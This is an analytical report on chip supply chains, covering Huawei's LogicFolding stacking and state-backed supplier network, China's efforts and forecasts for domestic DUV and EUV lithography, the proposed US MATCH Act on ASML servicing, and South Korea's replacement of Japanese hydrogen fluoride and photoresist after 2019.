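In May 2026 Huawei announced a technique called LogicFolding, which splits a processor into two layers and bonds them in a stack, so that some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the chip. He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's chip business, said the company would make 1.4-nanometre chips this way by 2031, three years after TSMC, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The 1.4-nanometre label refers to transistor density, which Huawei calculates by counting the transistors in both layers against the area of one. The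 transistors themselves would still belong to the 5-to-7-nanometre class.

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a phone that Huawei launched in October 2026. Huawei reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, 41 per cent less power use and a 13 per cent higher top speed. It measured the power saving and the speed gain at different settings, so a user cannot have both in full. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown showing that the lower layer is mostly cache memory and input-output circuits. The chip is still some way from stacking one layer of dense processing circuits on another.

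Large AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips. If 70 per cent of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good layers. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and Epoch AI calculates that about 1 per cent of stacks made from them would work. Stacking with LogicFolding also uses more wafers per chip, a drawback for Huawei, whose executives say that wafers are scarce. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips made on a denser process.

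### Huawei's supplier network and the state behind it

Huawei owns only part of the supply chain it depends on. It designs the chips and the systems, while SMIC makes the processors and CXMT much of the memory. It influences the rest of the chain through money, engineers and orders. In 2019 it set up an investment arm, Hubble, to buy stakes in Chinese chip suppliers. American Affairs describes Huawei as the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies, with some thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei backs makers of lithography parts and connects them with SMIC.

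Huawei is also moving into manufacturing. Patel and colleagues estimate that its network was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022. Much of that equipment is for fabs in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. If they reach volume production at 7 nanometres, Huawei could move most of its advanced chips there from SMIC. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has set a goal of about 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028.

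Huawei's ownership of companies in its network is hard to separate from the state's. Patel and colleagues say Huawei created the toolmaker SiCarrier, while the US House Select Committee on the CCP describes it as state-owned and heavily supported by Huawei. The committee estimates that China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014, and that the state provided another $73 billion in direct funding between 2014 and 2021. That money went to the whole industry, and Huawei benefited largely through its suppliers.

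Political backing may have helped Huawei as much as the money. According to American Affairs, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and China's main planning agency support Huawei's leading role. It also reports that SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs despite low and inconsistent yields. An ordinary foundry would probably have preferred more profitable work. Other Chinese chip companies resent Huawei's position, and the ministry that oversees the Big Fund thinks Huawei has too much influence.

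The Chinese government has also helped Huawei find customers. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, while American officials were allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip for use inside China. Those sales made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Huawei could therefore sell every chip it made, including ones that many buyers would otherwise have refused, and it gained paying users who found faults in its software.

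Even with this support, Huawei still depends on foreign technology. Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*, notes that Huawei had also called its phones free of American parts in 2019. A chip with no American parts can still be made on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese chipmakers paid the five largest foreign toolmakers $38 billion in 2024. The Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 but kept granting licences to supply it with equipment. American policy blocked Huawei's access to foreign foundries far more completely than it blocked SMIC's access to the equipment needed to replace those foundries.

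### What Huawei could not have done alone

A company without a friendly state could have copied some of Huawei's methods. It could have stockpiled parts while that was still legal, redesigned its chips around the memory it could buy, and connected more chips together. It would have needed another business to pay for several years of losses, as network equipment did for Huawei.

An AI company in Texas could not copy Huawei's relationship with SMIC. If the American government told TSMC to stop making the company's chips, it could tell Samsung and Intel to do the same, and SMIC cannot meet the demand it already has. Even Chinese chip designers have had trouble replacing TSMC. Biren, Moore Threads and several others lost access to it when the American government put them on the Entity List, and as of late 2025 SMIC had agreed to give them only limited capacity, according to American Affairs.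 They had the same domestic foundry and access to the same public funds as Huawei, but Huawei had priority.

A place at the front of that queue depends on the Chinese government. Huawei has put much of its supply beyond the reach of American officials, but Chinese officials can influence its foundry, investors and largest customers. An AI-run company that took the same route would have to persuade a government to sponsor it, and would then depend on that government for wafers.

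## China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

SMIC makes Huawei's chips on lithography machines it bought from ASML. China has been trying to build its own advanced lithography machines since 2002 and still depends on imports. Chipmakers are now testing the first few Chinese immersion DUV machines, and Chinese engineers have a prototype EUV machine that has not made a chip. The most detailed public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in June 2026 with The Substrate, a publication (not the X-ray start-up of nearly the same name). The forecast puts large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines around the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV.

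### How the machines work

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a mask's pattern onto a wafer. In a DUV machine, lenses reduce the pattern to a quarter of its original size. The machine prints one small rectangle, shifts the wafer and prints the next, around a hundred times per wafer.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

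R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses onto the wafer. Engineers can reduce the factor k with better masks and lighting, but not below 0.25. Older DUV machines use krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, and newer ones use argon fluoride (ArF) lasers at 193 nanometres. The film of water in an immersion machine raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. If k is 0.28, the narrowest line shrinks from 58 nanometres to 40.

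The narrowest lines an immersion machine can print in one exposure are about 40 nanometres wide, with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 80 nanometres. The finest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process repeat every 40 nanometres. To print them, the fab splits the pattern between two or more masks and prints the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first, a technique called multipatterning. If the second set lands 5 nanometres off, a gap that should be 20 nanometres wide becomes 15 and its neighbour becomes 25.

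A machine for 7-nanometre chips therefore needs very accurate alignment between exposures, which engineers call overlay. ASML's best immersion machines keep the alignment error to 2.5 nanometres while processing 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A rival machine could print equally fine lines and still be useless to a fab if it aligned them badly or kept breaking down.

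EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough for a machine with a numerical aperture of only 0.33 to print lines about 11 nanometres wide in one exposure. But almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even its mask is a mirror. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and still absorbs about 30 per cent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 per cent is left. ASML's light sources therefore deliver about 600 watts, and the mirrors have to be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre.

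An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. The German firms Carl Zeiss and Trumpf, which make the optics and the lasers, already led their fields before they started on EUV. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works only for ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it. ASML's contracts also forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013, but it still buys most of what goes into its machines from other companies. A newcomer copying an EUV machine would also have to copy much of this supplier network.

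### How long ASML took

ASML started in 1984 as an offshoot of the Dutch electronics company Philips, whose earlier research it could draw on. It shipped its first KrF machine in 1991, its first ArF machine in 1998 and its first immersion machine in 2004. Its 2015 machine, the NXT:1980Di, was good enough to make 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC began producing commercially in 2018.

Commercial work on EUV began in 1997 with an American-led consortium, which ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and a machine for volume production in 2017. It tried making the plasma from xenon before settling on tin. Samsung and TSMC put EUV into commercial use in 2019, and TSMC reached 5 nanometres with it in 2020. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had bought stakes in ASML to keep the work going. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV, but neither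 sold a commercial machine.

### The arithmetic of the June forecast

The AI Futures Project used this history to estimate when China would have two kinds of its own lithography machines in large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, and EUV machines for chips of 5 nanometres or better.

It estimated each date in two ways. The industry-level method starts with the year China started and adds the time the world's chip industry needed to get from first development to commercial production. The product-level method finds the ASML machine most similar to China's best machine and adds the time ASML and its customers needed to get from that machine to commercial production.

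China's attempt to build its own lithography machines builds mostly on the work of two companies. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, was long the state's main hope in lithography. Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, is a subsidiary of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. By September 2025, the chipmaker SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion lithography machine.

| Milestone and method | Time needed elsewhere | Starting point in China | Result |
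|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry-level, early | 30 years, from Nikon's first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry-level, late | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product-level, early | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
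| DUV, product-level, late | 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry-level, early | 23 years, from the EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | The "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry-level, late | 23 years, as above | Start of serious development, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product-level, early | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
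| EUV, product-level, late | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project treats the midpoint of each range as its median. The midpoints are 2035 and 2034.5 for immersion DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. These are base rates, simple estimates from past experience that a forecaster then adjusts. The group lists reasons to move these dates earlier or later but doesn't give adjusted dates. It says anyone who predicts either milestone for the 2020s needs a strong justification.

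The estimate depends on the starting year. SMEE's first programme failed to produce its intended DUV machine, and the government began another push in 2008. Counting thirty years from 2008 would give 2038 instead of 2032.

A deeper problem is that the forecast relies on the history of one company, ASML. Its customers moved to a new node about every two years, and none of them was asking for 7-nanometre production in 2008. The 30 years from research tool to 7-nanometre chips therefore partly reflect the pace of demand, which a latecomer with a fixed target has no reason to wait for. This makes the forecast too slow. But Nikon and Canon spent years on EUV without succeeding, so a forecast based only on ASML, which did succeed, leaves out the chance that China never will.

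### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

Chinese engineers know which approach to EUV worked, so they can skip dead ends such as xenon. According to the AI Futures Project, sources in the Chinese government's EUV project said their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML several times, and China owns many ASML DUV machines that its engineers can take apart and study.

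Money is less of a constraint than it was for ASML. The third phase of the state's Big Fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is an explicit target. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they would spend on research, whereas Chinese suppliers know the state wants the result. Demand could also be larger. ASML's early EUV customers, who mostly made phone chips, wanted tens of machines a year, and the AI Futures Project thinks Chinese firms could want more than 100. AI tools may also speed up some of the research. Tsinghua University is working on a different EUV light source based on a particle accelerator, but it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and is still an academic project.

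Chinese chipmakers have not wanted to use Chinese lithography machines. SMEE built a prototype ArF machine for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 and has sold very few since. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic machine in its fab. Their refusal is reasonable, because a fab that can get an ASML machine makes more working chips with it, but it deprives the Chinese toolmaker of experience. ASML improved its EUV machines by working for years with TSMC's engineers on real wafers.

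Chinese chipmakers may also be less useful partners than TSMC was. Their engineers have less experience telling whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer, and low yields leave them fewer good wafers to test on. Export controls on etching, deposition and inspection machines make it harder to set up an advanced line for testing an EUV machine.

China's suppliers of parts and materials are also behind. Many grew out of university research and have little commercial experience. According to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, and have barely begun work on photoresist for EUV. If Chinese machines depended on Japanese photoresist, Japan could still stop them by cutting off the supply.

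China's advantages are mostly in research, and most of the reasons to expect delay concern turning a prototype into a reliable factory machine. For EUV, that second stage took ASML and TSMC ten years, from the full prototype in 2010 to 5-nanometre production in 2020. If China had an equivalent prototype today and matched ASML's pace, it would reach 5-nanometre production in 2036. It does not have one yet, because its EUV machine relies mainly on foreign parts. The Chinese government could shorten the second stage by making fabs accept inferior machines, much as it has pressed SMIC to make Huawei's most difficult chips. So far it has done this more effectively for other equipment than for lithography.

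### The first immersion machines

On 27 July 2026, about a month after the forecast, the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. A Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and no website. It has absorbed engineers from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, so China's two main lithography efforts have at least partly merged.

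The machines are for the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that testing in fabs had begun. Reuters's source said the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's.

ASML's shares fell by about 8 per cent on the first report. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that the AI Futures Project's forecast was barely a month old and suggested that it was already out of date. On the face of it, the complaint is fair, since the forecast was for the mid-2030s and the machines were shipping in 2026.

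But the forecast was about large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips, and five machines for testing fall far short of that. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, so Aishengna's output for 2026 would be less than 4 per cent of ASML's, and even 20 machines in 2027 would be only about 15 per cent. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese machine can make chips at the 28-nanometre node with single exposures and is supposed to reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning. Nobody has published its overlay or the number of wafers it can process in an hour, which determine whether multipatterning is practical. Analysts at JP Morgan likewise wrote that volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

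The forecast had also accounted for most of the news. It started from the Yuliangsheng prototype that SMIC was already testing in 2025, and it mentioned the company's goal of mass production in 2027. The *Financial Times* had compared that prototype with ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008 or 2009, depending on the source. If the machines delivered in 2026 match the NXT:1950i, the product-level method with a 2009 release date gives 2026 + 6 = 2032 for a machine as good as the NXT:1980Di and 2026 + 9 = 2035 for commercial 7-nanometre production. The July news would then make the original range of 2033 to 2036 one year earlier. With a 2008 release date, the range stays the same.

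These dates depend more on which year of ASML's history China is compared with than on the recent news. *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, an article in Tom's Hardware, quotes a note by François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, saying that Chinese toolmakers "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", the year ASML shipped its first immersion machine. Counting from 2004 instead would put China at the two points in 2037 and 2040. But according to the article's account of the note, China's position could change within two to five years, once Chinese firms make immersion machines in quantity and chipmakers use them.

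There is better evidence than the July news that the DUV forecast is too slow. TSMC had to work out how to make 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines, and managed it only three years after the NXT:1980Di came out. SMIC already makes such chips on ASML's machines, so it could adopt a good enough Chinese machine more quickly. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. In February the heads of several Chinese chip companies, writing with academics in a Chinese journal, proposed that by 2030 China should have stable production at 14 nanometres and a trial line at 7 nanometres, using only domestic equipment. Even this ambitious plan puts large-scale 7-nanometre production after 2030. On this evidence, immersion DUV looks about as likely in the early 2030s as in the mid-2030s.

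Japanese suppliers could disrupt Aishengna's production targets for 2026 or 2027. Many of the critical parts in its machines come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware says that delays in supplying parts limit production to about five machines in 2026. If Japan restricted exports of these parts, Aishengna might have trouble making even five. The goal of 20 machines in 2027 depends on a domestic parts industry that does not exist yet.

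### An EUV prototype without chips

China's EUV programme is much further from production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year, housed in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. It used parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report. By August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware.

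The main obstacle is optics. The team has struggled to get mirrors as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

Both dates are consistent with a forecast of the late 2030s. In 2008 AMD and IBM used one of ASML's demonstration EUV machines to print a layer of a working test chip, and commercial EUV production began 11 years later. If China made its first test chip in 2030 and then kept to ASML's pace, it would begin commercial production in 2041.

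China's light source is also behind ASML's. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype that it said contained 90 per cent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the prototype produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources are 40 times as powerful. If speed rose in proportion to power, a machine that could process 200 wafers an hour at 600 watts would process five at 15 watts. ASML's first full prototypes ran at around 10 watts, and the company did not demonstrate 250 watts until about 2017.

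Other Chinese groups have got further on individual measures. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, an electrical discharge. Another team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent. But laboratory results are weak evidence of whether a source can run for months without stopping.

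Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China's announcements of progress may be partly intended to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument about local governments, which compete for money and recognition from Beijing.

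CSIS gives the example of Xizhi, a machine that the city of Hangzhou announced as a milestone. Xizhi draws circuits directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons, to a claimed precision of 0.6 nanometres. Even if that precision is real, the machine is no substitute for EUV, because it draws circuits point by point and is far too slow to make chips in volume.

These motives are a reason to discount announcements, but nobody announced the Shenzhen prototype. Public knowledge of it comes from Reuters's sources. If the programme keeps its best work secret, it could be further ahead than it looks.

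### Localisation shares, targets and results

Lithography has lagged behind the rest of China's equipment industry. Chinese fabs bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by Tom's Hardware. The government's target was 30 per cent. The domestic share was more than 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, 25 per cent in metrology (the measurement and inspection of wafers) and 18 per cent in lithography.

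Even 18 per cent probably overstates China's position in lithography. Most of that share is machines for older chips and for packaging, which needs much coarser patterns. ASML had 98.7 per cent of the world market for immersion machines in 2024. The 18 per cent is also hard to believe as a share of spending. Chinese buyers accounted for a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, about €8 billion, so domestic firms would have needed sales of at least €1.7 billion to reach 18 per cent. SMEE sells few machines, and most of them are cheap. The association may have counted machines instead of money, in which case a simple packaging tool counts as much as an ASML scanner costing tens of millions.

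Etching was easier to localise because several foreign firms make etching machines and no step depends on a single supplier. A fab can try a Chinese etching machine at one undemanding step, compare the wafers and then move it to harder steps. Chinese toolmakers have made good use of this. Naura, whose products include etching and deposition machines, overtook the American firm KLA in 2025 to become the world's fifth-largest equipment maker by sales. Its progress also helps SMIC work without EUV, since multipatterning needs many extra rounds of etching and deposition.

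The government has a much worse record on its lithography targets. In 2002 it assigned SMEE to build a dry ArF machine. SMEE fell well short, and the government renewed the effort in 2008. The "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 made domestic EUV a goal, and ten years later the country had one prototype that produced light. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023 but has never deployed it in a fab. In December 2025 it won a government contract worth about $16 million for a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nanometres, which is probably closer to what it can reliably build.

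TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030* (2026) reports that the February journal article, co-written by a co-founder of SMIC, described the country's chip industry as "small, fragmented and weak". The article called for a national effort to combine separate advances in lasers, optics and wafer stages in one machine. The merger of teams at Aishengna looks like a step towards this.

The government has also begun to deal with the lack of customers. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese makers. A fab could meet this quota with etching, deposition and cleaning machines and still import its lithography machines, so the rule does not guarantee Aishengna many orders. If SMIC used dozens of Chinese immersion machines in production, that would be much stronger evidence of progress than any announcement of a new machine.

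China has spent more than two decades trying to build its own lithography machines, with public money, a protected home market and thousands of engineers. It has reached the stage of testing a machine comparable to one that ASML sold in about 2009. No company could count on similar support, yet to escape the lithography chokepoint by building its own machines, it would have to do much better than China has. A company would find it far easier to buy ASML's machines while it still can, but how long they stay useful depends on who maintains them.

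### Servicing and the MATCH Act

The United States pressed the Netherlands in 2019 to stop ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, and the Netherlands has never allowed one to be shipped there. Later Dutch rules restricted exports of the better immersion machines. But China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 alone, and it can still buy the NXT:1980Di under licence for some fabs. These imported machines make all of China's advanced chips, so a ban on sales limits only how many more machines a fab can add.

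A ban on servicing would reduce the output of machines already in place. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, its optics slowly degrade under ultraviolet light, and its moving stages need regular adjustment to keep a chip's layers aligned to within a few nanometres. Without ASML's engineers and spare parts, a fab would probably lose accuracy first, which would hurt multipatterned 7-nanometre chips before simpler ones. Chinese fabs have prepared for this by using independent engineers and grey-market parts, so the decline might be gradual. Replacing the fleet would be slower than maintaining it, because at 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need nine years to match the 180 that China imported in those four years.

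The MATCH Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026, would use both powers. The original version would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, as well as the servicing of machines they already own. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to align their own rules. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, estimated that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. According to Faisal, negotiators have since softened the servicing ban so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

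A licence requirement may suit oversight better than a complete ban on servicing. Engineers who regularly visit a fab know which machines are running and roughly how heavily they are used, and a ban would end those visits. With a licence requirement, the American government could allow some servicing, ask for information in return and still threaten to refuse future licences.

A complete ban would also give Chinese chipmakers their strongest reason yet to adopt Chinese lithography machines. Their reluctance to do so is one of the main reasons to expect slow progress, so the ban could cut China's chip output in the next few years but also end its need for ASML sooner. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter compared with the 2030s.

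The MATCH Act is one of three chip measures that supporters want to attach to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Faisal reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three measures, and that the Banking Committee chair's support was the last approval they needed. The MATCH Act looked less secure four days later, when the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said that it was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

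The Dutch government wants the bill dropped. It has called the proposed American control over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions together. The Dutch have a commercial reason to object as well as a legal one, because ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

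Washington can put pressure on the Netherlands, but ASML's engineers, spare parts and export licences are mostly under Dutch control. The strength of the lithography chokepoint therefore depends on agreement between the two governments. The MATCH Act is testing that agreement while China still depends on ASML.

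## Chip chemicals in South Korea and rare earths in Japan

A fab can run a lithography machine for decades, but it uses up chemicals every day, and the country that supplies them can withhold them. Japan threatened to withhold chemicals from South Korea in 2019, and China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010 and again from 2025. South Korea cut its purchases of one Japanese chemical by 86 per cent between 2018 and 2020, whereas Japan still cannot get enough of some rare earths sixteen years after China first withheld supplies. Both countries had money and skilled chemists, so the difference must come mostly from the materials and who else could make them.

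### Japan's licence rule of July 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. Until then, one bulk licence had covered many shipments. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers, and photoresist carries the circuit pattern. The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, is a plastic used mainly in flexible displays, so it matters little for AI chips. Japan's trade ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of such goods, which also have military uses. Press reports mostly described the rule as retaliation for a 2018 judgment in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

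South Korea's purchases of the three chemicals from Japan were tiny compared with its chip exports. It bought about $509 million of them in 2018, including grades that the rule did not cover, according to customs figures in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024), a statistical study of the dispute. South Korea exported about $127 billion of semiconductors that year.

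The table gives Japan's share of South Korean imports. The first column comes from CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019), and the other two are trade association figures in Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

| Chemical | January to May 2019 | All of 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
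| Photoresist | 92% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The first two columns differ too much to reflect a real change within one year, at least for polyimide. The sources probably used different product categories. The same problem affects photoresist. Japan's rule mainly covered resist for EUV machines, and the controlled grades made up less than 1 per cent of their customs category by quantity. South Korea could therefore have replaced all of its Japanese EUV resist without much change in the overall figure.

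Samsung and SK Hynix had no production setbacks in the first 100 days, according to the Korean trade paper ETNews, and there is no record of a later stoppage. Makioka and Zhang found a dip in South Korean chip exports at the end of 2019, but demand for memory chips was falling at the time, and they call the result inconclusive. The dispute is weak evidence that the two companies could have survived a real cut-off, because Japan never imposed one. It approved some shipments of photoresist and hydrogen fluoride in August 2019, and in December it allowed three-year bulk licences for photoresist, as Shilov (2019) reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*. It lifted the remaining restrictions in 2023.

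### How South Korea replaced hydrogen fluoride

Crude hydrogen fluoride is easy to make by reacting the mineral fluorspar with sulphuric acid, and China is the largest producer. The hard part is removing traces of arsenic, phosphorus and other elements that would ruin a chip. Japanese firms bought crude hydrogen fluoride from China and purified it. They made less than 5 per cent of the world's hydrogen fluoride but about 70 per cent of the grade used for etching, according to *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019).

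South Korean companies therefore only had to master purification, and some were already close. In January 2020, six months after Japan's announcement, the South Korean government said that the chemical company Soulbrain could mass-produce liquid hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking. Its reported purity was twelve nines, or about one part impurity per trillion, comparable to that of the leading Japanese maker, Stella Chemifa. Samsung was using South Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production by September. SK Materials, a sister company of SK Hynix, began mass-producing the gas form in June 2020. South Korea had previously imported all of this gas, according to Asia Economy's *SK Group Starts Mass Production of Hydrogen Fluoride Gas*.

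South Korea's imports of chipmaking-grade hydrofluoric acid from Japan fell from $66.9 million in 2018 to $9.4 million in 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. They recovered a little in 2021, but Japan's share of the total rose only from 12.9 to 13.6 per cent. A fab that has tested a new supplier's acid and found that it works has little reason to switch back.

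The Japanese bank Mizuho says South Korean chipmakers must have known about the risk since at least 2011, when an earthquake disrupted Japanese supplies. Although the switch was quick, they had not made it earlier because testing a substitute meant stopping a profitable production line, and importing from Japan was the most efficient way to buy. The new rule made the tests worth their cost.

South Korea promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) over seven years to develop domestic production of 100 strategic items, a list it later expanded to 338. That money can explain only a little of the success with hydrogen fluoride, since the government announced it in August 2019 and Soulbrain had its process ready by January 2020. Some of the wider spending had poor results. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of firms in the materials, parts and equipment sector whose profits did not cover their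 financing costs doubled.

South Korea was also less independent than the import figures suggest. Its refiners still needed raw acid from China, and ETNews warned in November 2019 that China's control of this raw material could make it a bigger threat than Japan. Some South Korean producers worked through joint ventures with Japanese chemical firms. Some of the extra imports from Taiwan may also have come from Japanese-linked plants, since Goodman and colleagues identified at least one hydrogen fluoride producer there with a Japanese affiliation.

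### Photoresist from a Japanese firm in Belgium

Samsung solved its photoresist problem faster, by turning to RMQC, a plant in Belgium that the Japanese chemical company JSR runs as a joint venture with the Belgian research institute imec. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that buyers had switched to EUV resist, at $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. According to the logistics company DHL, Samsung secured up to ten months' supply. It presumably took delivery in instalments, because photoresist keeps for only three to six months.

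Kim (2021), in *Interactions between Japan's "weaponized interdependence" and Korea's responses*, distinguishes "decoupling from Japan" from "decoupling from Japanese firms". For EUV resist, South Korea at first decoupled only from Japan. That was enough to avoid the rule, which covered shipments from Japan. It would have helped less against a Japanese government determined to stop the supply and willing to pressure the Japanese firm JSR itself. A state-backed Japanese fund has since bought JSR, so the government probably has more influence over the company now than it did in 2019.

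Other attempts to find a supplier outside Japan's influence had mixed results. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested in Inpria, an American maker of EUV resist, but JSR bought it in 2021, as Jang reports in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*. The American company DuPont announced a photoresist plant in South Korea in January 2020, and the South Korean company Dongjin Semichem developed a resist for ArF lithography. South Korea's reliance on Japan for imported photoresist fell slowly, from 93.2 per cent in 2018 to 65.4 per cent in 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025).

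Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable effect on trade in fluorinated polyimide, probably because the rule covered only a fraction of the category. Display makers could also use ultra-thin glass instead in some folding screens.

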